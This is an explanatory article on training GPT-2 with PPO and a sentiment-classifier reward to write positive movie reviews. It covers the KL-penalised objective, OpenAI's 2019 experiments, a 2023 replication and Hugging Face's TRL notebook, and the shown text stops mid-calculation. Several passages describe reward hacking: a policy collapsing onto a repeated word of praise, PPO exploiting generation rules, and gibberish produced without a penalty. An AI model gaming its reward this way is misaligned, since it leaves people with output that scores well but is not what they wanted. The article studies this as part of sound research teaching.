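# Training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews: the standard small-scale RLHF task

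## What the task is and the ideas it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments. People compare texts the model has written, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its texts score well with the second model. A complete run needs labellers, several large models and a lot of engineering. For years, researchers who want to study the reinforcement learning stage by itself, and students who want to see it work, have therefore used a smaller task: training GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to write positive movie reviews. During training, the reward comes from a sentiment classifier instead of human judges. The classifier is a model trained on labelled reviews to score how positive a text is. The design goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models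 from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded GPT-2 for continuing passages from books in a positive tone.

### One training step

A single training step is easiest to follow in *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial notebook from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The program takes the first few words of a real review, such as "I watched this with my", and GPT-2 adds a few more. The program then passes the combined text to the classifier, whose score becomes the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm slightly changes GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the changed model and a new batch of openings. In Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a public log of such a run, the whole process takes about two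 hours on one graphics card.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning the rule that picks the next action. Here, each action is the next piece of text. The program also keeps an unchanged copy of the model from before reward training, called the reference model. For every continuation, the program computes the text's probability under both models and lowers the reward when the text is much more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

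The classifier's raw output for each label is a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit. Hugging Face uses the logit for "positive" directly as the reward. It is 2.56 for the text "this movie was really good!!" and −2.73 for "this movie was really bad!!". Combined with the logits for "negative", these convert to probabilities of about 99.2% and 0.6% that the text is positive. At 99.2%, a text's probability can rise almost no further, but its logit, and so its reward, can keep rising for as long as the policy finds wording that the classifier scores higher.

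### The model and the reviews

Given some text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the description page for the smallest version, OpenAI trained the model on 40 gigabytes of unlabelled text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

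OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) came out in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, and one with 774 million about six months after the first. OpenAI was then still holding back the largest, with 1,558 million. For the sentiment task, the notebook uses the 124-million version, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the 774-million one, called GPT-2-large. Older texts often give 117 million for the 124-million version because OpenAI at first published a wrong count. The small model is tiny by present standards, but people still use it. Hugging Face counted about ten million downloads in one month of 2026.

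The reviews come from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), through a dataset that *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced for research on sentiment classifiers. The dataset has 50,000 labelled reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page, which distributes them, describes them as "highly polar" and lists 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, plus some unlabelled reviews. The labels are based on each reviewer's rating of the film. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, four out of ten or lower counts as negative, seven or higher counts as positive, and no film has more than 30 reviews. Reviews rated five or six are left out, so a classifier trained on this set has no training examples from the middle of the scale.

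Most versions of the task fine-tune GPT-2 on IMDb reviews before using any reward. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further next-token training on examples of the desired kind of text. Hugging Face made one pass through the data, while Rafailov and colleagues continued until the model stopped improving. Before SFT, GPT-2 might continue "This film was" as a news item or a forum post, but afterward it continues it as a review. The training reviews are as often negative as positive, so SFT trains the model to write reviews, and the reward is then used to make them positive. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT, so the program measures drift from the way people write on IMDb rather than on the web at large.

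### The objective

Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

- x is the prompt, the opening words of a review from the dataset.
- y is a continuation that the policy writes for that prompt.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the classifier's score for prompt and continuation together.
- E[ … ] is the average over prompts and over the policy's continuations.
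- π(y|x) is the probability of continuation y after prompt x under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model.
- KL( π ‖ π_ref ) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own continuations. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. At β = 0.2, each nat costs 0.2 units of reward.

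Two examples show how large a nat is. Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are complaints, and the policy stops writing complaints but keeps everything else in the same proportions. Each remaining text is then twice as likely as it was under the reference model, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the policy instead always writes one text that the reference model would produce one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

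Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some randomness in what the policy writes, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is valid. It is also part of the definition of the task, because a sentiment score measures only tone, and the pull towards the reference model keeps the text coherent and on the subject. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) adds an argument that holds even for a flawless reward. A language model should be able to write many different reviews, but without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for first place, because any other text would lower the average.

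### The best possible policy

With the penalty in place, one formula gives the policy that maximises the objective. For each prompt,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for their sentiment reward in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the proof, which takes only a few lines.

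Fix a prompt. The objective is then the policy's average of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task is now to minimise the average of

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y) / β

The second term equals the logarithm of exp( r(x, y) / β ), and it can move inside the first:

log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) ]

The denominator's values sum to Z(x) over all continuations, so dividing it by Z(x) gives a probability distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at π = π*.

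The formula multiplies each continuation's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A very rare continuation can therefore become common if its reward is high enough, but one that the reference model could never produce stays impossible. A gloomy opening, which lowers the score of every continuation by the same amount, doesn't change the best policy, because the common factor cancels against Z(x). Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They concede that this reading offers little guidance on practical settings such as β.

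An invented example shows how much that setting matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations. The first is a complaint, with a probability of 0.500 under the reference model and a reward of −2 from the classifier. The second is ordinary praise, with a probability of 0.499 and a reward of +1. The third is a single word of praise repeated over and over, with a probability of only 0.001 but a reward of +4.

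At β = 1 the three weights are 0.500 · e⁻² ≈ 0.068, 0.499 · e¹ ≈ 1.356 and 0.001 · e⁴ ≈ 0.055. Their sum is about 1.479, and dividing each weight by it gives the second row of the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Best policy at (invented example) | Complaint | Ordinary praise | Repeated word | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | −0.50 | 0 |
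| β = 1 | 4.6% | 91.7% | 3.7% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 55.2% | 44.6% | 2.34 | 2.77 |
| β = 0.2 | about 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 4.00 | 6.91 |

At β = 1 the result is roughly what one would hope for. Ordinary praise has mostly replaced the complaints, although the repeated word is already 37 times as common as it was. At β = 0.5 the repeated word is almost as common as ordinary praise, and below about 0.48 it is more common. At β = 0.2 it has more than 99.9% of the probability. The reference model and the classifier are the same in every row. The policy in the last row is the exact solution to the stated problem, not the result of a training failure, and anyone who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement down the table.

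Filling in the last two columns for every value of β traces a curve called the reward–KL frontier, which shows the highest average reward that any method can reach at each amount of drift. Researchers use it to compare training methods, because a high reward means little unless they know how far the policy drifted to get it.

### How PPO gets there

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because even a ten-token continuation has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Ordinary gradient training does not apply directly either, because the policy picks discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass from the classifier's score back through those picks to the weights. Most early versions of the task therefore approach the best policy by trial and error, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues,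 instead rearranges the formula for π* so that Z(x) drops out and no reinforcement learning is necessary.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy first writes a batch of continuations, and each one receives its score minus the penalty for drift. The algorithm then goes over the batch several times, raising the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected and lowering the probability of those that led to worse ones. The expected score comes from a value function, an extra output of the network that learns to predict the score from the text so far. Without it the signal would be very noisy, because a decent continuation of a hostile opening may score low and still be better than what usually follows such an opening. PPO also uses clipping to keep each adjustment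 small. For every token, it compares the new probability with the probability at the time of writing. Once the ratio has gone above 1.2 for a good token, or below 0.8 for a bad one, pushing it further no longer improves the training objective. In the robot tests, clipping at this width averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of a disastrous result on one of the seven tasks. The penalty against the reference model is still needed with clipping, which limits how far the policy moves in one batch, because many small steps in the same direction can still carry it a long way.

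### What a full RLHF pipeline has besides

The movie-review task usually involves no human feedback. In the full pipeline, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of the same text and asked them to pick the best. They trained a reward model on those choices, starting from the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and then used PPO to train the language model to score highly on it. In the small task, an off-the-shelf classifier replaces both the labellers and the reward model. The classifier reflects some human judgment because it learned from viewers' ratings of films, but nobody compares GPT-2's continuations with each other.

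Replacing human labellers with a fixed classifier removes much of the difficulty of RLHF. Labellers often disagree, and Korbak and colleagues quote agreement rates of 68% and 72% from two larger projects. A reward model trained on such choices is an estimate, and it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the texts that the labellers saw. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues in some of their runs collected new labels and retrained the reward model while the policy was learning. A fixed classifier avoids these problems because experimenters usually treat its score as the ground-truth reward. This is why Rafailov and colleagues could measure a reward–KL frontier. By the same convention, the review in the invented example that consists of a repeated word of praise counts as the best of the three.

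## OpenAI's 2019 experiments with a sentiment reward

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, GPT-2 continued passages of fiction, not movie reviews. Ziegler and colleagues took the passages from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. Later versions of the task used IMDb movie reviews.

The paper contains two sentiment experiments. The "mock" task used the classifier's score as the reward, to test the method in a setting where the right answer is available. In the human-label task, people picked the most cheerful of several continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices.

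### The set-up

The main model was the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but the published curves for the mock task come from the 124-million-parameter version. Before reward training, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BookCorpus. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy added 24 more.

They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the model's raw scores for the next token by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. This favours likely tokens. A token twice as probable as another at temperature 1 is about 2.7 times as probable at 0.7. The reference model uses the same temperature, so the sharpening itself doesn't count as drift.

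The classifier was a small six-layer network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The reward was its log odds that a text is positive, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability it assigns to "positive". The reward is 0 when p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The Hugging Face notebook uses the logit for "positive" alone. The sentence of praise that scores 2.56 there would score about 4.8 as log odds, so the same β has a different effect in the two versions.

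Training ran for 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one continuation. At 1,024 episodes per batch, that is about 1,950 rounds of generating continuations and updating the model. PPO made four passes over each batch.

### What a known reward makes it possible to measure

When the reward comes from people, nobody can look up its true value, so it is unclear whether a mediocre policy results from a reward model that learned the wrong thing or from reinforcement learning that failed to optimise the reward model. Using the classifier as the true reward lets researchers distinguish these two causes.

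Ziegler and colleagues first asked how many human choices a reward model would need. They simulated a labeller who sees four continuations of one prompt and always picks the one with the highest classifier score. The reward model r never sees those scores. It learns only from the picks, on the assumption that a labeller picks continuation b with probability

exp( r(x, y_b) ) / [ exp( r(x, y_0) ) + exp( r(x, y_1) ) + exp( r(x, y_2) ) + exp( r(x, y_3) ) ]

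For instance, if r gives four continuations scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula predicts that the labeller picks them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the picks in the data as probable as possible. Adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the picks don't determine the zero point of r. OpenAI fixed both the zero point and the scale by normalising r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's texts. The scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

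With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks, the policy reached almost the same classifier score as one trained on the classifier directly. The comparison used five random seeds, all at a target of 8 nats. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward model than with the real reward. These label counts are close to a best case, because simulated labels contain no mistakes or disagreements between labellers.

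### Estimating the best possible policy

A known reward also makes it possible to ask how far PPO falls short of the optimum. Nobody can list every continuation, as the formula for the best policy requires, but a large sample from the reference model can stand in for the full list. For one prompt and one value of β, the estimate goes like this:

1. Draw N continuations from the reference model and score them, which gives r₁, …, r_N.
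2. Give each one the weight wᵢ = exp( rᵢ / β ).
3. Take the weighted average of the scores, Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ. This estimates the average reward of the best policy.
4. Divide that average by β and subtract the logarithm of the mean weight. This estimates the KL divergence, because log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] equals r(x, y) / β − log Z(x), and the mean weight is an estimate of Z(x).

Repeating this over many prompts and values of β traces the reward–KL frontier without training any policy at all.

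The method breaks down when the best policy is far from the reference model, because the texts that policy favours may never appear in the sample. In the invented example with three continuations, the repeated word of praise has a probability of one in a thousand, so a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time. When it does, the estimate at β = 0.2 is a reward of about 1.0 at 0.7 nats, while the true values are 4.0 at 6.9 nats. As a rough rule, a policy k nats away needs several times eᵏ samples per prompt, which is roughly ten thousand at 8 nats and more than a billion at 20. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore plot the optimum only for moderate divergences. Beyond that range, their trained policies kept gaining reward while their text became less natural, but there was no plotted optimum to compare them with.

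Where the comparison was possible, PPO was still significantly short of the estimated optimum after 2 million episodes, the length of the main experiments. Much longer training largely closed the gap. A PPO curve in this task therefore shows what PPO reached with a given amount of training, and it can lie well below the frontier.

### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose the divergence in advance and let the program adjust β until the policy got there. At each step t it computes a clipped relative error and then updates β:

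e_t = clip( ( KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target ) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t · ( 1 + K_β · e_t ), with K_β = 0.1

Here clip limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 nats. At 11 nats the error is 0.1, and β goes up by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β goes up by 2%. At 5 nats β goes down by 2%. Since β can never change by more than 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps. That is slow enough that a few odd batches have little effect, but still fast relative to a run of about 1,950 steps.

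With a constant β, the experimenter fixes the weight of the penalty on drift, and the final divergence depends on the run. The controller instead adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a value the experimenter chooses. On the frontier, this means choosing a position on the horizontal axis and training for the highest reward at that divergence. With no penalty, the mock task produced gibberish.

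### The experiment with human labels

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the labellers for the human-label task. They saw an excerpt and four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. They had written instructions to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the mood implied by events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. Because of this last rule, the model was rewarded for such text when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The labellers also received about 50 comparisons labelled by the researchers as guidance. In an earlier design, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, but they used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

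The program showed labellers only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text at that period so that they wouldn't have to read unfinished sentences. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1, which after normalisation is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. The controller's target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for a sister task, in which labellers chose the most vividly descriptive continuation.

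Labellers then compared the finished models on 1,024 excerpts, with three people voting on each. The table gives the share of excerpts on which the majority preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices. "Offline" means all the labels were on the original model's texts, and "online" means labelling continued as the policy changed.

| 5,000 offline labels, compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
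|---|---|---|
| The model before reward training | 88% | 86% |
| The model trained on the classifier | 77% | not compared |
| 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

In the first row of their table, Ziegler and colleagues report that people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for sentiment, but in their introduction they give 86% without separating the two tasks. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, resolves the discrepancy by giving 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The 77% figure is the same in the text and the table.

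The last two rows show that neither more labels nor fresher ones improved the results here. Results got worse only below 5,000 labels. That figure is not directly comparable to the mock task's 20,000 to 60,000 labels, because the two tasks used different measures of success. The measure in the mock task was how closely a policy could match the score of one trained on the exact reward, while in the human-label task it was only which of two texts a majority liked better.

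### How much the 77% figure shows

Labellers preferred the output of the model trained on human choices to that of the classifier-trained model in about three excerpts out of four. This is the most interesting result for the later history of the task because it directly tests using a classifier in place of people.

The published samples give some idea of why. In one scene, a woman named Ailia rises to face a man named Gunnar. The classifier-trained model continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The model trained on human labels continued with "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." Elsewhere the classifier-trained model ended a continuation with "I love that story. You should read it again." These lines would score highly in a product review but are odd in a novel. Seven of the human-trained model's nine published sentiment samples contain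 a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained model and none from the original. Nine samples are too few to establish much, but they suggest that each model learned the signs of happiness that most easily raised its own reward.

One reason for caution about the 77% result is that the labellers who judged the models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". The result shows that the policy learned what these labellers reward, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. OpenAI reports that in the paper's summarisation experiments, labellers preferred summaries copied from the source to ones written by people, and the researchers disagreed with them. With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error on 77% is only about 1.3 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how much the result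 would change if both models were retrained. The researchers had no estimate of this, so they left out error bars.

The labels themselves were noisy. For 100 queries that five labellers had each answered, Ziegler and colleagues worked out how often two people chose the same continuation out of four:

| Who is compared on sentiment | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% |
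| An author and a labeller | 44% |
| Two authors | 62% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% as the agreement between authors and labellers. The detailed table in its appendix, which these figures follow, has it as the agreement between two labellers.)

The fine-tuned model won 88% of its comparisons, even though agreement on the best of four continuations was only 38%. Much of the disagreement was probably over near-ties, because the four continuations all came from the same model and many must have been about equally cheerful. A reward model fitted to thousands of such choices can still learn what they have in common. The final comparison was also easier, since it set texts from two different models side by side and took a majority of three votes.

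### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published code for training the reward model and the policy, along with trained models and some of the human labels. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced on the *lm-human-preferences* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the package contains no code for collecting labels, and OpenAI had tested it only with the 124-million-parameter model, on a machine with eight V100 graphics cards. The public code covers only the offline case.

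Labellers compared texts from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but the code released with their labels trains the 124-million-parameter version. The reward model is therefore trained on text from a stronger model than the one it scores. OpenAI later archived the project with a note that the code "may no longer work".

### The 2023 replication

By 2023 OpenAI's code was hard to run because it depended on an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt it in PyTorch, the library most researchers now use, and described the work in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They also ran the original code for comparison, which needed eight V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets.

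The replication's learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness were nearly identical to those of the original code. The curves in the project's public files cover ten random seeds per task with the 124-million-parameter model. The close match is good evidence that the published procedure does what the paper describes. This evidence is limited to scores and divergences during training on the human-label task, with a reward model trained on OpenAI's 5,000 old labels. It doesn't test the 77% figure, which would require new human judgments.

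In *lm-human-preference-details*, the programmer vwxyzjn printed samples from a run of OpenAI's code that show how the penalty affects single texts. The continuation "He's a nice guy. I think he's a nice guy." scored 2.71, which the penalty reduced to 2.23 because the text was 3.18 nats more probable under the policy than under the reference model, or about 24 times as probable. "You are a good man. You are a right man." scored 2.20, which the penalty reduced to 0.55 because the text was 11 nats more probable under the policy, or about 60,000 times as probable. Both results imply a β of 0.15, the starting value in the released code. The code's default target is 6 nats on both tasks, so a run with default settings drifts less from the reference model than the paper's 10-nat sentiment model.

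Huang, Liu and von Werra set out to list the details that a working program needs but a paper leaves out. One is how to distribute the reward over a text: the program subtracts a penalty at every token and adds the score only at the last one. In their example, the log probabilities of three tokens differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, and the text scores 0.4. At β = 0.15, the tokens receive rewards of about +0.05, +0.01 and +0.30. The first two rewards are slightly positive because those tokens are less probable than under the reference model. A single token's penalty can therefore be negative, even though the KL divergence as a whole cannot.

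The program samples at a temperature of 0.7, so it must also divide the logits by 0.7 when it computes the probability of the sampled text. Otherwise, it computes that probability under a different distribution from the one the text was sampled from. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

The replicators gave most space to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's size, plus a small constant ε to keep the divisor away from zero. TensorFlow adds ε at full size from the beginning. PyTorch's formula amounts to a much smaller ε in the first steps, which makes the early changes larger even if the user enters the same ε in both. Over the first two epochs of training, Hugging Face found that the largest increase in any token's probability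 was a factor of 1.23 with TensorFlow's Adam and 1.81 with PyTorch's. PPO's clipping also took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's version. Rewriting that version to follow TensorFlow's formula brought the factor down to 1.25.

The choice of Adam implementation hardly affected the final performance of the 124-million-parameter model. GPT-2-xl, the largest version, was more sensitive. With PyTorch's Adam, its divergence on the sentiment task spiked to 17.5 nats in one run, almost three times the target. An independent researcher who saw such a spike could easily have blamed β or the reward rather than the optimizer.

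The replicators reproduced the 2019 paper's curves for the sentiment task but not its summarisation results. One summarisation run took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000 in rented computing. Its reward went up, but its summaries did not show the copying that OpenAI had reported, and the replicators left those tasks out. A follow-up, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), used a different family of models, Pythia, to reproduce the summarisation results of a later OpenAI project.

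## The Hugging Face notebook for positive movie reviews

In 2020, Leandro von Werra, who later helped rebuild OpenAI's experiment, published TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a small open-source library for training language models with PPO. Its main example adapted the sentiment task to use movie reviews instead of novels and ran on one graphics card instead of eight. Hugging Face now maintains the library.

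*Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, a copy of the early project description from GitHub, helps explain why the example was easy to reuse. The library supported only GPT-2, and for each update its training class, PPOTrainer, took prompts, responses and one number per response as the reward. In the shortest demonstration, GPT-2 continues "This morning I went to the" and gets a reward of 1.0 whatever it writes. The reward could also come from a person, a rule or another model, so users could change it without changing the reinforcement learning code.

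### The public checkpoints

In this version, the IMDb dataset supplies the text for supervised fine-tuning, the labels for training the classifier and the review openings used as prompts. Von Werra also put the fine-tuned model and the classifier online, so anyone who runs the notebook can start with PPO.

The policy starts from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) called gpt2-imdb. According to Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB*, von Werra joined the reviews into one file, with an end-of-text marker between them, and trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on one pass through it. The file contained all 50,000 reviews, including the half that Stanford sets aside for testing. GPT-2 has therefore already been trained on the reviews whose openings it has to continue, and the set-up has no unseen reviews. One pass is probably too little for it to memorise many of the reviews.

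The classifier, distilbert-imdb, is a DistilBERT model, a smaller and faster version of Google's text-reading model BERT. The early notebooks trained a full BERT, and the current notebook's explanations still call the classifier BERT, although the code loads DistilBERT. PromptLayer's *distilbert-imdb*, a catalogue entry for the model, lists an accuracy of 92.8% after one pass through the training data. That figure may not apply to the notebook, where the classifier scores fragments of 6 to 22 tokens, many of which end before the reviewer has given any opinion.

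Rafailov and colleagues tried these default models for the DPO paper but found the generated text low in quality and the rewards "somewhat inaccurate", so they replaced both models with larger ones, according to the appendix reprinted in HackerNoon's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*. The notebook and DPO experiments both train a GPT-2 on IMDb, but their results come from different policies and rewards.

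Von Werra also published the policy after reward training as *gpt2-imdb-pos-v2*. Readers can download it and generate reviews without training anything.

### From a review to an update

The notebook that Hugging Face published with version 0.1.1 of the library starts with the 25,000 training reviews. It drops reviews of 200 characters or fewer and cuts each of the remaining 24,895 to its first few tokens. The settings list prompt lengths of 2 to 8 tokens and response lengths of 4 to 16, but Python ranges exclude the upper end, so the actual lengths are 2 to 7 and 4 to 15. Descriptions of the task usually repeat the figures from the settings.

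For each update, the program takes the next 256 openings, picks a random response length for each, and has GPT-2 write that many tokens. The classifier scores each opening together with its response. PPO then makes four passes over the batch, with a frozen copy of gpt2-imdb as the reference model.

In the notebook, GPT-2 samples from its full distribution. Many text generators allow only the most probable tokens, which makes the text more fluent, but during PPO this would cause the same kind of mismatch as an uncorrected sampling temperature. The notebook also switches off the minimum length, a rule that stops a model from ending its text early. Weights & Biases notes that PPO had exploited some of the generation rules in earlier runs.

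The code has a small flaw in how it separates the response from the prompt. It takes the last N tokens of the output, where N is the requested response length. If GPT-2 ends a review early, those N tokens include the end of the prompt, which the code then treats as part of the response. This should be rare, since few reviews end within their first 22 tokens.

PPO also has to decide how much each token contributed to the final score. For token t, it uses an estimate called the advantage:

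A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t

- r_t is the reward at token t: the drift penalty and, at the last token, the score.
- V_t is the value function's prediction, before token t, of the reward still to come.
- δ_t is the surprise at token t, the amount by which things turned out better than predicted.
- γ discounts later rewards. The notebook sets it to 1, so it has no effect.
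- λ sets how much later surprises count for earlier tokens. The notebook sets it to 0.95.

If the last token of a 15-token response turns a lukewarm sentence into a rave, that token gets full credit for the unexpected rise in score. The first token, 14 places earlier, gets 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, of that credit. Because responses are so short, every token gets noticeable credit for the final score.

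### Settings and cost

Hugging Face took most of the remaining settings from Ziegler and colleagues but made the experiment much smaller.

| | OpenAI's mock task (2019) | Hugging Face notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 32–64 tokens of a book | 2–7 tokens of a review |
| Response | 24 tokens | 4–15 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
| Reward | log odds of "positive" | logit for "positive" |
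| Responses per update | 1,024 | 256 |
| Updates | about 1,950 | 79 |
| Responses in total | 2 million | about 20,000 |

The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight change, is 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the documentation for the same version, describes this value as the default, but the default in the code is 1 × 10⁻⁵. A user who relies on the default therefore trains with a learning rate about 30% lower than the notebook's.

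A run takes about two hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. That is roughly 90 seconds per update and just under three responses per second. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* shows that PPO's weight updates took most of the time in an early run, followed by text generation. A faster classifier would therefore have saved little time.

The program goes through the reviews once, in stored order, and stops after 20,224 of them. If the dataset is sorted by label, as the usual copy is, the prompts switch from one label to the other partway through the run. This could shift the reward curve slightly even if the policy stayed the same, though the prompts are only the first few tokens of each review and carry little sentiment. A later version of PPOTrainer can shuffle the reviews.

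### What sixteen samples show

At the end of the notebook, the original model and the trained one each continue the same 16 openings. The classifier scores all 32 texts.

| Reward on 16 openings | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Median | −0.55 | 2.48 |

The mean rises by 1.53. Hugging Face gives no measure of spread, but a standard deviation of about 2 is reasonable if scores cluster near +2.5 and −2.5, as those of the notebook's two test sentences do. The standard error is then 0.5 for each mean of 16 scores and about 0.7 for the difference between the two means, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.1 to 2.9. The true error may be somewhat smaller because both models continue the same openings, but the samples are still compatible with anything from a barely visible effect to nearly complete success.

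The median is less reliable than the mean here, though it looks more impressive. When about half the texts are clearly positive and half clearly negative, the median falls in the gap between the two groups, and one or two texts moving from one group to the other can shift it by several points. The final median of 2.48 and mean of only 1.69 suggest that some failures remained, because a mean that far below the median requires a minority of low scores. For example, thirteen texts at 2.5 and three at −1.8 would give almost exactly these figures.

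The training log provides better evidence, since it records the average of 256 scores at every update. With the same assumed spread, the standard error of each average is about 0.13. Weights & Biases describes a wide range of mediocre scores in the first ten updates of von Werra's early run, and later a solid band of positive ones. There is therefore little doubt that the reward rises, but the size of the increase is less certain, and a single run can't show how much the result varies between random seeds.

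Testing on 800 openings would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.1 and, at the speed of the training run, would take less than ten minutes. The result would still not include the KL divergence of the finished policy, which is needed to compare the run with the reward–KL frontier.

### Why the run misses its KL target

The notebook uses the kind of controller that OpenAI introduced in 2019, with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.2. Hugging Face notes that the divergence will probably not have reached the target by the end of training, and suggests training longer or starting with a higher β. A higher β pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which would help only if the divergence were too high, so the policy has evidently drifted past 6 nats.

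The settings explain why the controller can't bring it back in time. PPOTrainer builds the controller from the starting β, the target and a third number, the horizon, which is 10,000. OpenDILab, an open-source reinforcement learning project, publishes the code of a controller with the same three inputs. Its update rule is OpenAI's, except that n / horizon takes the place of the constant K_β, where n is the number of steps since the last update. The notebook counts each response as one step, which is why 20,000 steps in batches of 256 make 79 updates. So n is 256. Clipping again limits the error to 0.2, and the largest possible change in β per update is

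0.2 · 256 / 10,000 = 0.00512, or about 0.5%

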